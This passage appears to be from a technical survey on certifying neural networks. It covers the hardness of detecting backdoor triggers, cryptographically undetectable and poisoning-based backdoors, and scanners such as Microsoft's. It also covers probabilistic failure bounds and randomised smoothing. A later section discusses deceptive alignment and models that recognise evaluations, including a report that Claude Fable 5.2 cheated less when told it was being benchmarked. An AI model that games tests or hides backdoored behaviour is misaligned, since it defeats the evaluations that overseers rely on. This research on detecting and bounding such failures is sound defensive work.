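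*CBD* (2023) gives a guarantee about a detector instead of a network. The detector is guaranteed to catch any trigger within a region defined by how robust the trigger is and how much it changes the input. If the detector finds nothing, the network could still have a trigger outside that region.

### Discrete and continuous search

Many scanners search for triggers by gradient descent, which requires treating a trigger as a set of real numbers. Wurm shows that such a search can report a trigger that no attacker could use.

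When the alphabet contains only 0 and 1, a continuous search can report a trigger that the alphabet doesn't allow. For example, a formula with the single clause "a or not a" is always true. In the network from the hardness proof, the attacker controls a, and the target class wins if M is below ½. M is 1 when a is 0 or 1, so neither value is a trigger. But when a is ½, the network gives both "a" and "not a" the value 0, which makes M 0, so a continuous search would report ½ as a trigger.

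This is also why the proof of Σ₂ᴾ-completeness does not carry over to real-valued patterns. The real-valued problem is still in Σ₂ᴾ, but nobody has proved that it is Σ₂ᴾ-hard.

Wurm suggests that the same effect may explain why scanners often reconstruct triggers that nobody planted. This is plausible for coarse alphabets, such as black and white stickers, but much less so for ordinary images. If a can take 256 grey levels, the attacker can choose 128/255, which is almost ½. M is then about 0.004, far below ½, so the pattern is a real trigger. For images, accidental triggers like those in the tanh network are at least as good an explanation.

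Pham and Sun's proofs that no real-valued pattern within a range is a trigger also hold for images with 256 grey levels, because every pattern of grey levels within that range is also a real-valued pattern. But a reported trigger needs another test after its values are rounded to grey levels, because rounding may stop it from working.

For text, rounding is a bigger problem. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and most lists of numbers do not correspond to any token. A continuous search may therefore find a trigger that nobody can type, and a verifier that covers the whole range of numbers may fail to prove that no trigger exists, even if none of the 10²⁵ five-token phrases is one.

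## Backdoors designed to escape detection

Wurm's theorem about triggers describes only the worst case, but a dishonest supplier can deliberately make a backdoor hard to find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key, which it uses to sell customers small changes that guarantee approval of their applications, such as changes to the last digits of the amount requested.

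Such a backdoor consists of two programs. One produces a network and a key, and the other uses the key to turn any input into a nearby input that the network classifies differently. Unlike the triggers in the previous section, the change may depend on the rest of the input. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time program can distinguish the network from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

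### Observers with and without the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a supplier can plant a backdoor in a network trained by any procedure, and that observers who can only submit inputs and read outputs cannot detect it. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography depends on them. Without the backdoor's key, no efficient program can find even one input on which the altered network and the original differ, so testing the network's accuracy does not reveal the backdoor. Seeing examples of inputs altered to trigger the backdoor does not help an observer make new ones either.

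An observer who has the weights might still notice something unusual in the network. A second theorem covers this case, but only for certain training methods. One is random Fourier features, in which the first layer has random weights and cosine activations, and training sets only the output layer. The backdoor is undetectable even to someone with the weights and the training data if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. The supplier can run exactly the training algorithm the customer asked for, on the customer's data, and tamper only with the random numbers. A proof that the supplier followed the agreed procedure would therefore have to cover the source of randomness too.

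*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) allows any training method but requires the supplier to obfuscate every network before delivery. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but is very hard to understand. A company might do this to protect trade secrets. The theorem assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes it infeasible to tell apart the obfuscated versions of any two programs of the same size that compute the same function.

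An attacker cannot make tiny numerical changes to a language model's input, so for these models the theorem also assumes a way to hide a string of bits in an ordinary-looking prompt, for instance through a choice of typing errors. A prompt that contains the right string makes the model behave like a second, malicious model.

| What the observer has | Networks covered | Assumptions | Do examples of altered inputs reveal how to make more? |
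|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Any | One-way functions | No |
| Weights and training data | Random Fourier features | Hard lattice problems | Yes |
| Weights and training data | One hidden layer of ReLU units with random weights | Hardness of finding a hidden sparse pattern in random data | Yes |
| Weights | Any network, obfuscated after training | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation | No |
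| Weights | Any language model, obfuscated after training | The same, and a way to hide bits in a prompt | Not settled |

The condition on obfuscation is strong. The theorem compares a backdoored, obfuscated network with an honest, obfuscated one, so it does not show that a backdoor could be equally hard to detect in weights that came straight from training. A customer could refuse to accept obfuscated networks. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

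### What undetectable backdoors imply for verifiers

Undetectable backdoors also limit what verifiers can prove about honest networks. Suppose an honest training method produces robust networks, and a sound verifier can prove in polynomial time that a tenth of them are locally robust at a given input. In a backdoored network, every input has a nearby input with a different classification, so the verifier never proves local robustness. Its output would then distinguish honest networks from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. An efficient sound verifier must therefore fail on nearly all of the honest networks too, even though they are robust.

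This argument applies only if the certificate covers changes as large as those the backdoor uses. With random Fourier features, these changes can be small. For a network with d inputs, their Euclidean length is about dᵋ for any small exponent ε, compared with about √d for naturally arising adversarial examples. With 10,000 inputs and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 2.5 against 100, ignoring constant factors. The theorem is asymptotic, however, so a verifier may still succeed on a particular small network.

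### Average-case and worst-case hardness

Wurm points out that his theorem and the cryptographic ones do not imply each other. His theorem concerns the worst case, whereas an attacker needs a method that produces hard cases nearly every time and a key that makes those cases easy.

Kalavasis and colleagues use a flawed scheme to illustrate why NP-hardness is not enough to hide a backdoor. An attacker might place the backdoor behind a logical formula, so that any values that make the formula true activate it. An honest network would instead contain a formula that no values make true. Telling the two kinds of formula apart is NP-hard, but this only means that, if P ≠ NP, no efficient program is right about every formula. For any one formula the attacker picks, a short program with the solution stored in it can detect the backdoor immediately. Cryptography therefore relies on average-case hardness,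 which means that randomly generated problems are hard too.

The cryptographic theorems cannot show that trigger detection is among the hardest problems in Σ₂ᴾ. Anyone with the key can quickly demonstrate the backdoor by running the network on two inputs, so finding such a backdoor is in NP, however hard it is.

Wurm's classification is unconditional, but it rules out a fast algorithm only if P ≠ NP. Undetectable backdoors require the stronger assumption that one-way functions exist, which might be false even if P ≠ NP.

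### Backdoors from poisoned data

Most known attacks on language models rely on poisoned training examples, like the images with white squares in Pham and Sun's experiments, rather than on tampering with weights or random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if the rule that decides which inputs activate such a backdoor enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, the backdoor cannot be both easy to install and infeasible to reconstruct. Training that installs the rule learns it from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by repeating the training.

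Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the attacker used 10,000 activating examples. Under one rule, a sequence activated the backdoor if the number in a secret position was at least 512. The attacked models followed this rule on new sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. The other rule combined all 16 numbers using secret random weights. For this rule, the attacked models and the defender's models both had about 50% accuracy, no better than chance, although the attacked models had partly memorised their training examples.

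The theorem assumes that the defender has examples that activate the backdoor, but an auditor who receives an unfamiliar model usually has none. In another experiment, the backdoor required up to ten secret strings to appear together, and the defender used an existing search method to find examples. This worked for up to eight strings, but with ten, most runs failed to recover the rule within 10,000 samples.

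Kaneko's theorem also doesn't cover attackers who set the weights directly, as other researchers did when they built cryptographic functions into a language model. A customer who knows how a model was trained therefore has more reason for confidence than one who receives only the weights.

### Checking one input for a backdoor

Even if nobody can tell whether a network has a backdoor, it may be possible to tell whether a particular input activates one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

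1. The attacker chooses an original function from a given class and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. Chance draws a trigger input from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the same class that differs from the original at the trigger input, but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input, or the altered function with the trigger input, and must say which.

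With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on the VC dimension of the class. This measures the class's flexibility as the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. The defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, but otherwise has no such guarantee.

The defender wins by learning a new function from random inputs labelled by the suspect function. These samples rarely include an altered input, so the new function will probably give the original answer at the input in question. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote and raises an alarm if the vote disagrees with the suspect function. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, the chance of error is provably at most about 1.5%.

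Large networks are a much harder case. The VC dimension of ReLU networks generally grows at least in proportion to the number of weights, so for a network with a billion weights, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that alter far fewer than one input in a billion. The general strategy also takes exponential time.

A defender limited to polynomial time can still win for every efficiently learnable class of functions. But for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, the defender can do little better than guess, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. This holds even if the attacker changes the output on only one input. Neural networks can simulate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no polynomial-time defence can work for all neural networks.

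Backdoors can be much easier to detect in restricted classes of functions. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. If all inputs are equally likely, a defender only needs to count the questions. A random input reaches a given answer 40 questions deep with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, so an input that reaches it is suspicious. This check takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call it a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function arrives at its answer.

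These results depend on the trigger input being chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, either function could be the original and the other the altered version, and for some very simple classes of functions the defender could do no better than guess.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces methods that remove backdoors without first detecting them, and compares this to washing germs off one's hands.

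Suppose a program should add numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y without knowing where the errors are, a user can draw a random number u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so a majority vote over many values of u is almost certainly right.

The paper proves similar guarantees for machine learning tasks whose correct answers have a suitable structure. If those answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial, the method can clean the network's answer to one input at a time. If they are close to certain Boolean functions, including shallow decision trees, it can produce an entire clean model. These conditions concern the task, so the guarantee holds however the supplier built the network, and the user only needs to query it. But nobody has shown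 that the correct answers to ordinary-language questions have such a structure, and the paper describes its results as preliminary.

A more widely applicable defence adds random noise to several copies of the input and averages the network's outputs. This neutralises changes much smaller than the noise. However, an attacker who knows the noise level can make larger changes, or corrupt the network's answers for all inputs near a chosen one.

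Further training can also weaken backdoors in language models. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) presents Locphylax, which plants known backdoors in a suspect model. The unknown backdoor tends to cluster with the known ones inside the model, and fine-tuning then restores harmless outputs for all of them. This reduced the attacks' success rate to 4.41% on average. A backdoor designed to withstand training might survive this method. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function and gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

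### Scanning language models for triggers

Microsoft's backdoor scanner, which has the most detailed published tests of any, looks for traces that training on poisoned data tends to leave. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026) describes how backdoored models memorise poisoned examples and can often be made to reproduce them in full, including the trigger. The scanner prompts a model with the special markers that normally frame a conversation, collects the model's output and picks out suspicious phrases.

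The scanner then scores each phrase by three signs described in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). A trigger draws the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, it makes the output much less random, and it often works even when incomplete. If the trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, for instance, the first few letters may be enough. This helps a great deal because the scanner does not have to find the exact trigger among 10²⁵ possible five-token phrases.

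Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that gave a fixed response to their trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner also reconstructed working triggers for most of the six models that wrote insecure code when triggered.

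*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes another detector, which examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. The original version wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate. A version that corrects for the overall size of the changes flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoored model in that test. The detector also worked on versions of GPT-2 and Qwen, but the threshold for Qwen was based on a single clean model. The false alarms support the concern in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, by Yan, Mo and colleagues, that high accuracy on standard benchmarks may not carry over to models trained under other conditions.

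Some methods reveal what a backdoor's trigger is about without finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of one such method on a model based on Llama-2-7B with the same "DEPLOYMENT" trigger. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them activated the backdoor, so an auditor would still have to search for the trigger.

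A clean scan is evidence against a backdoor, but how strong it is depends on who might have planted one. Suppose 1% of the models from some source have backdoors like those in Microsoft's main test. The scanner misses 12% of these, so a clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.12%. If the attacker knows the scanner and has trained the model not to respond to incomplete triggers, a clean result may be very weak evidence. Microsoft warns against treating the scanner as a "silver bullet".

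Even without such an attacker, a clean scan does not certify that a network is free of backdoors, because a trigger may leave none of the traces the scanner checks for.

### Misbehaviour that nobody planted

Researchers are interested in backdoors partly because they worry about deceptive alignment, in which an AI system learns to cooperate when it detects signs of training and to behave differently when those signs are missing. Christiano and colleagues compare such a system to the altered function in their game. The system agrees with a fully cooperative one on almost all inputs seen in training and differs on rare ones.

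The backdoor game is an imperfect model of deceptive behaviour because its trigger input is chosen at random and the attacker must work with it, whereas deceptive behaviour would come from the architecture and the training data. A defence that learns a new function from the original's outputs might therefore fail, because similar learning produced the deception. Christiano and colleagues have more hope for mechanistic defences, which might detect the part of a model that recognises training, but they know of few examples.

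Developers also have an advantage over the bank in the loan example, because they can inspect the entire training process. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation, although it may well produce a mechanism that is hard to understand. In the game with Boolean circuits, the defender could easily recognise the trigger input if they had the original key from which the attacker built the altered circuit. Training records might help developers in a similar way.

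The empirical evidence comes mostly from backdoors that researchers planted. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. Internal features separated the triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models trained to misbehave when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A linear classifier of the model's internal activity ranked a random triggered prompt above a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time (an AUROC above 99%), although its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. This is encouraging for monitoring a model in use, but misbehaviour that develops without deliberate training might not leave such a clear signal.

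It would also be harder to scan for, because there would be no poisoned examples for the model to reproduce, and the trigger might be a situation that many different prompts could create, such as the model believing that nobody is watching. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by their meaning, such as any sign that the year is 2028. Their methods, which assume that the auditor already knows what the bad behaviour is, recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

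## Claims about how often a model fails

When nobody can prove that a model never fails, a developer may still be able to show that it fails rarely. The claim then has this form:

for a random input from D, the probability that the model violates the specification is at most p.

Here D is a probability distribution, so the claim depends on how likely each input is as well as on which inputs the specification allows. For example, the message scorer can produce a score above 1.5. If t and w are independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, this happens for 3/64 of messages, or about 4.7%. In a population of messages where t never exceeds 0.75, no message scores above 1.5.

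### Counting the failures

A complete verifier can stop at the first counterexample, but a program that computes an exact failure rate has to count all of them. Counting the solutions to an NP problem, rather than deciding whether one exists, is a problem in the class #P (pronounced "sharp P"). Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that every problem in the polynomial hierarchy could be solved in polynomial time by a program that could get one #P answer in a single step. In the worst case, computing an exact failure rate is therefore at least as hard as certifying the absence of triggers, even though "fails rarely" sounds like a weaker claim than "never fails".

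Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) prove in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that counting a network's violating inputs is #P-complete. They allow each input a fixed number of decimal places, which makes the count finite. The proof translates logical formulas into networks in a way that preserves the number of solutions. Sälzer and Lange's clause network shows how this can work. For the formula "(p or q) and (not p or q)", its output reaches 1 at exactly two inputs, (p = 0, q = 1) and (p = 1, q = 1), which are also the only two assignments that make the formula true.

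To count violations exactly, Marzari and colleagues use a complete verifier to check whether any input in a box violates the property and whether any satisfies it. If the box contains both kinds, they cut it in half and repeat the checks on each half. Otherwise the whole box is either safe or unsafe. In their worked example, with two input variables and two decimal places, they find 8,951 violations among 10,201 inputs, a rate of 87.7%.

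Their approximate method, CountingProVe, follows a single random path through the cuts:

1. It samples some violations and cuts the box so that about half of them lie on each side.
2. It keeps one side at random and repeats the first step until the exact method can finish the remaining box in a fraction of a second.
3. After s cuts, it multiplies the number of violations in that box by 2ˢ and lowers the result by 1.4%.

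The average result is then 1.4% below the true count, however uneven the cuts are. By Markov's inequality, a single run gives too high a count with probability at most 98.6%, which is almost no guarantee, so Marzari and colleagues take the lowest of 350 runs. The chance that all 350 are too high is at most 0.986³⁵⁰, or about 0.8%. The lowest count gives a lower limit on the failure rate, and counting the safe inputs in the same way gives an upper limit.

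The table shows some of their results on a desktop computer. The first three networks have two hidden layers of 32 units and random weights. The last is an ACAS Xu network that should never rate "clear of conflict" as the worst advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

| Network | Inputs | Exact rate | Time | CountingProVe's interval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 2 | 55.22% | 196 min | 54.13% to 57.5% | 34 min |
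| Random weights | 5 | None | Over 24 h | 48.59% to 52.22% | 124 min |
| Random weights | 10 | None | Over 24 h | 74.25% to 77.23% | 300 min |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | None | Over 24 h | 2.35% to 5.22% | 240 min |

Plain sampling would have given intervals about as narrow in far less time. By Hoeffding's inequality, 12,000 random inputs are enough to estimate any failure rate to within 1.5 percentage points with 99% confidence, and networks this small can process them in about a second. CountingProVe's guarantee is also statistical, so the hours of verification add little here.

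Unlike an estimate from sampling, an exact count is a proof, and it includes failures too rare to appear in a sample. Other verifiers use branch and bound to compute guaranteed upper and lower limits on the failure probability, but *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) notes that the computation this requires grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

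### Sampling and the rule of three

Sampling requires only the ability to run the model. If the model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ᵖⁿ. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so after n trials without a failure, a tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/n. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/n. If exactly one trial fails, the 95% limit is 4.7/n.

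This formula doesn't include the model's size. To bound the failure rate at one in a thousand, a tester needs 3,000 trials for either the message scorer or the largest language model, although each trial takes more compute on the language model. A bound of one in a billion requires three billion trials. If each response has 500 tokens and a million tokens cost one dollar, the trials would cost $1.5 million, which a large developer could afford. Pham and Sun's sequential test for triggers uses similar reasoning.

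The 95% describes the testing procedure, and it holds only if the developer runs the test once. Suppose a developer retrains the model after each failed test and tests again until a version passes. A version with a true failure rate of 3/n has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of 20 such versions passes is 64%.

### Inputs that the sample leaves out

The limit of 3/n applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. If no input is more than k times as likely in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in the test. This lets a tester allow for moderate changes in what users ask. It doesn't help against an attacker, who can send only inputs that almost never occur in the test.

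A backdoor trigger is the extreme case. Suppose one of the 10²⁵ possible five-token phrases activates a backdoor, and each of three billion test prompts contains one random five-token phrase. The chance that any of them contains the trigger is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the model would almost certainly pass. The conclusion that it fails on fewer than one in a billion random prompts would be true, but anyone who knew the phrase could make it fail at any time.

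A small rate can also add up to many failures. A service that answers a billion prompts a day could meet a limit of one failure per million prompts and still fail a thousand times a day.

### Models that recognise tests

A language model may behave differently in a test even if the test prompts resemble real ones. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, write that models often recognise an evaluation, guess what it measures and occasionally change their behaviour in response. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models.

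A model that behaves differently when it detects a test can greatly weaken a statistical claim. Suppose a model misbehaves only on inputs it doesn't classify as tests, and it classifies 90% of test inputs, but no inputs in real use, as tests. The measured failure rate is then only 10% of the rate in real use, so n trials without a failure support an upper limit of 30/n on the real rate instead of 3/n. If the model classifies every test input as a test, no number of trials supports any limit. Testers usually can't correct for this, because they would need to know how often the model classifies test inputs as tests and how that changes its behavior.

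A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave differently, or better. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use, on long tasks where the models had to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect.

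A newer model did change its behaviour when merely told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. Telling the model, in one added sentence, that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced its cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative. If it holds up, a tester who measured 7% would underestimate the cheating rate in situations that don't look like tests by a factor of about five, and a larger sample would not correct the error.

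A developer can avoid this problem by measuring failures in real use, but only after users have been exposed to them. The count also leaves out any failure that monitoring misses, and monitoring is getting harder. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests frontier models before their release. According to its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), these tests indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

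### Randomised smoothing

Sampling can also support a claim about every input in a region if the randomness is part of the system. Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), works this way. It builds a new classifier, g, from any classifier f. To classify x, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of x, runs f on each and returns the most common class.

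The certificate says that g gives the same class for every input within a certain Euclidean distance of x. Let p be the probability that f gives the most common class on a noisy copy of x. If p is above ½, the distance is

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so with σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99 the radius is 0.58.

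The formula works because a small change to x moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. In the worst case, f gives another class on exactly the part of the space that the cloud moves towards. A change of length d then lowers the probability of the original class from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a change of 0.25 lowers it from 99% to about 91% at worst. The original class remains the most probable until d reaches R.

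Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the certifier estimates a lower limit by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that the stated radius was too large. If all the copies get the same class, the lower limit on p is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ. Even a billion matching copies would raise the radius only to 5.7σ. Large radii therefore require more noise, which makes images harder to classify. Using a network with about 25 million parameters, they certified 49% of ImageNet test photographs as correctly classified for every change of length up to 0.5. The smoothed classifier was right on 67% of unaltered images, compared with about 76% for an ordinary network of the same design.

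This method avoids two problems of ordinary testing. The tester knows the noise distribution exactly, because the tester chose it, and a theorem covers the changes that an attacker might make. But the certificate applies only to g, so a developer who deploys f alone has no guarantee, and deploying g means running the network many times for each answer. Like other local certificates, it covers only one image and its neighbourhood.

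### Bounds on the responses to one prompt

Language models add another kind of randomness, because the same prompt can produce many different responses. A model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to these probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to compute guaranteed limits on how often a model's response to a given prompt satisfies a property.

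BEAVER needs a program that checks whether a complete response has the property. It then builds a tree of possible responses:

1. It starts with the empty response, which has probability 1. The limits are 0 and 1.
2. It picks the most probable response that it hasn't dealt with yet.
3. If that response is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probabilities of all next tokens and adds each continuation to the tree. Such a run is called a forward pass.
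4. If the response is complete, the checking program examines it. A response that passes raises the lower limit by its probability, and one that fails reduces the upper limit by its probability.
5. BEAVER repeats steps 2 to 4 until no remaining response has a probability above a chosen tolerance.

In Wadhwa and colleagues' worked example, a toy model answers a request to list files, and a response fails if it contains a dangerous command such as "rm", which deletes files. The tolerance is 0.08. The first pass gives "ls" a probability of 0.60, "echo" 0.15 and "rm" 0.12. After eight passes, BEAVER has found three complete responses that pass, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.18 and 0.10, and one that fails, with a probability of 0.09. The probability of an acceptable response is therefore between 0.58 and 0.91. The gap of 0.33 is the total probability of the responses BEAVER has not explored.

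The limits hold at every step, so a user can stop at any time. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no method that extends one unfinished response per pass can reach the same tolerance in fewer passes.

The experiments used five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and 300 prompts for each of three tasks. Each prompt combined a request with instructions designed to make the model misbehave. The baseline samples complete responses and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones, so its limits are guaranteed too. A prompt counts as risky if the probability of an acceptable response is below 90%.

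| Kind of failure | Longest response | BEAVER's passes per prompt | Time per prompt | Average gap between limits (Qwen3-4B) | Baseline's passes, relative to BEAVER's | Prompts BEAVER proved risky, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked email address | 16 tokens | 19 | 3.5 s | 0.004 | 13 times | About equal |
| Toxic text | 32 tokens | 538 | 123 s | 0.224 | 4.4 times | 7.6 times |
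| Insecure code | 32 tokens | 1,139 | 133 s | 0.247 | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |

The number of passes did not grow with the size of the model. On toxic text, Llama-3.3-70B took an average of 511 passes and Qwen3-4B took 560. For the Llama model, BEAVER bounded the average probability of a non-toxic response between 2.2% and 23.7%, while the baseline bounded it between 1.1% and 97.2%. Wadhwa and colleagues also compared BEAVER with a method by Mahdi Nazeri and colleagues that gives only a lower bound on the probability of failure. With a similar budget on 50 toxicity prompts for Gemma-3-12B, that method proved 20 prompts risky and BEAVER proved 47.

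However, the baseline is a weak form of sampling because it ignores how often each response recurs. On toxic text, BEAVER used 595 passes per prompt for Gemma-3-12B, enough to sample about 19 full-length responses. If three of the 19 were non-toxic, the standard 95% interval would run from 3% to 40%, while BEAVER's average limits were 3% and 32%. Ordinary sampling is therefore nearly as good for estimating common failures, and BEAVER's main advantage is that its limits are certain.

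Proving that failures are rare is much harder for BEAVER than proving that they are common, because everything it leaves unexplored might be a failure. To save memory, it also discards unlikely tokens, which on average accounted for about 2% of the probability on the two tasks with longer responses. With these settings, it could seldom have proved a failure rate much below 2%. Lowering the tolerance narrows the gap slowly. For insecure code on Qwen3-4B, the gap was 0.393 at a tolerance of 0.01, 0.247 at 0.001, and 0.153 at 0.0001, and each tenfold reduction in tolerance took about five times as many passes. If this trend continued, a gap of one in a million would take roughly 10²² passes per prompt.

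Longer responses make this worse, because their probability is spread over more possible texts. For models that reason at length before answering, Wadhwa and colleagues therefore sample the reasoning and bound only the answer. They looked at samples from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking whose reasoning contained code that passed the security check, and in 49% of them BEAVER proved the resulting answer risky. In the cases they inspected, the code in the reasoning had stopped before the insecure line.

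Each bound BEAVER proves applies to one prompt, one way of choosing tokens and one checking program. To make a claim about many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues go back to sampling. BEAVER proved that 155 of the 300 insecure-code prompts sampled for Llama-3.3-70B are risky, so with 95% confidence, at least 45.9% of the 4,096 prompts in that collection are risky. This claim is statistical, and it covers only prompts of the kind they generated.

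### Model checking over several tokens

In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) build a similar tree but pass it to a model checker, a program that checks statements about systems that change step by step. Their tool, LLMCHECKER, treats each partial text as a state and each next token as a random move between states. A user can ask for the probability that a text eventually becomes biased, or that it stays free of bias at every step. This approach can describe how a text develops, whereas BEAVER's checking programs return one verdict on a complete response.

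To keep the tree small, LLMCHECKER follows only the most likely tokens at each step. It stops adding tokens when their total probability reaches a threshold α or their number reaches k. Gross and colleagues give α = 0.9 and k = 3 as an example, because Google's Gemma model reaches 90% with three tokens on average. All other tokens lead to a single final state that the tool doesn't explore further.

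With three tokens per step, ten steps give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 texts. If those tokens cover 90% of the probability at each step, the texts cover only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the total probability. A result of zero for biased text therefore means that none of the explored texts is biased, but the other 65% could contain any amount of biased text. The result is a sound upper limit for the full model only if the user adds the probability of the unexplored final states.

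### Estimating failures too rare to sample

One way to estimate a small failure probability is importance sampling, in which the tester draws inputs from a distribution that makes failures more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose that a score above 1.998 counts as a failure of the message scorer. If t and w are uniform between 0 and 1, 0.75 messages in a million fail. The tester can instead draw both values between 0.99 and 1, where 0.75% of messages fail. Only one message in 10,000 falls in that range, so the tester divides the measured rate by 10,000. A sample of 10,000 gives about 75 failures and an error of around 12%. Ordinary sampling would need 100 million messages for the same precision.

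This works because the tester knows where the failures are. If the network also failed on some inputs where t is below 0.01, the sample would miss those failures, and the estimate would be too low without any sign of a problem. The limit of 3/n holds wherever the failures are.

Multilevel splitting requires less knowledge in advance, but it needs a score that rises as an input gets closer to failure. The tester first estimates how often the score exceeds a low threshold, then generates variants of the inputs that exceeded it and estimates what fraction of them exceed a higher one. If 10% of inputs pass each of six levels, the estimated probability of failure is one in a million. Stefan Webb and colleagues applied this method to image classifiers in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2019).

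Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compared several estimators on small transformers. Importance sampling did best, followed by methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity, and both beat ordinary sampling.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues predict the highest probability of a harmful response among many more prompts than they test. They measure this probability for each test prompt, however small it is, and track how the highest value grows with the number of prompts. They then extrapolate using the statistics of extreme values. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

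A forecast of this kind assumes that the worst prompts in use continue the pattern of the worst prompts in the test. This assumption fails if a trigger works only as a complete phrase, because only prompts with the whole phrase have a raised probability of failure. Multilevel splitting fails on such a trigger for the same reason, since it can't use partial matches to find the whole phrase.

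## Transformers and the size of frontier models

The proofs in the earlier sections mostly concern ReLU networks with a fixed number of inputs. Current language models are transformers, which read texts of varying length and multiply quantities that both depend on the input. Both features make certification harder, even in small models.

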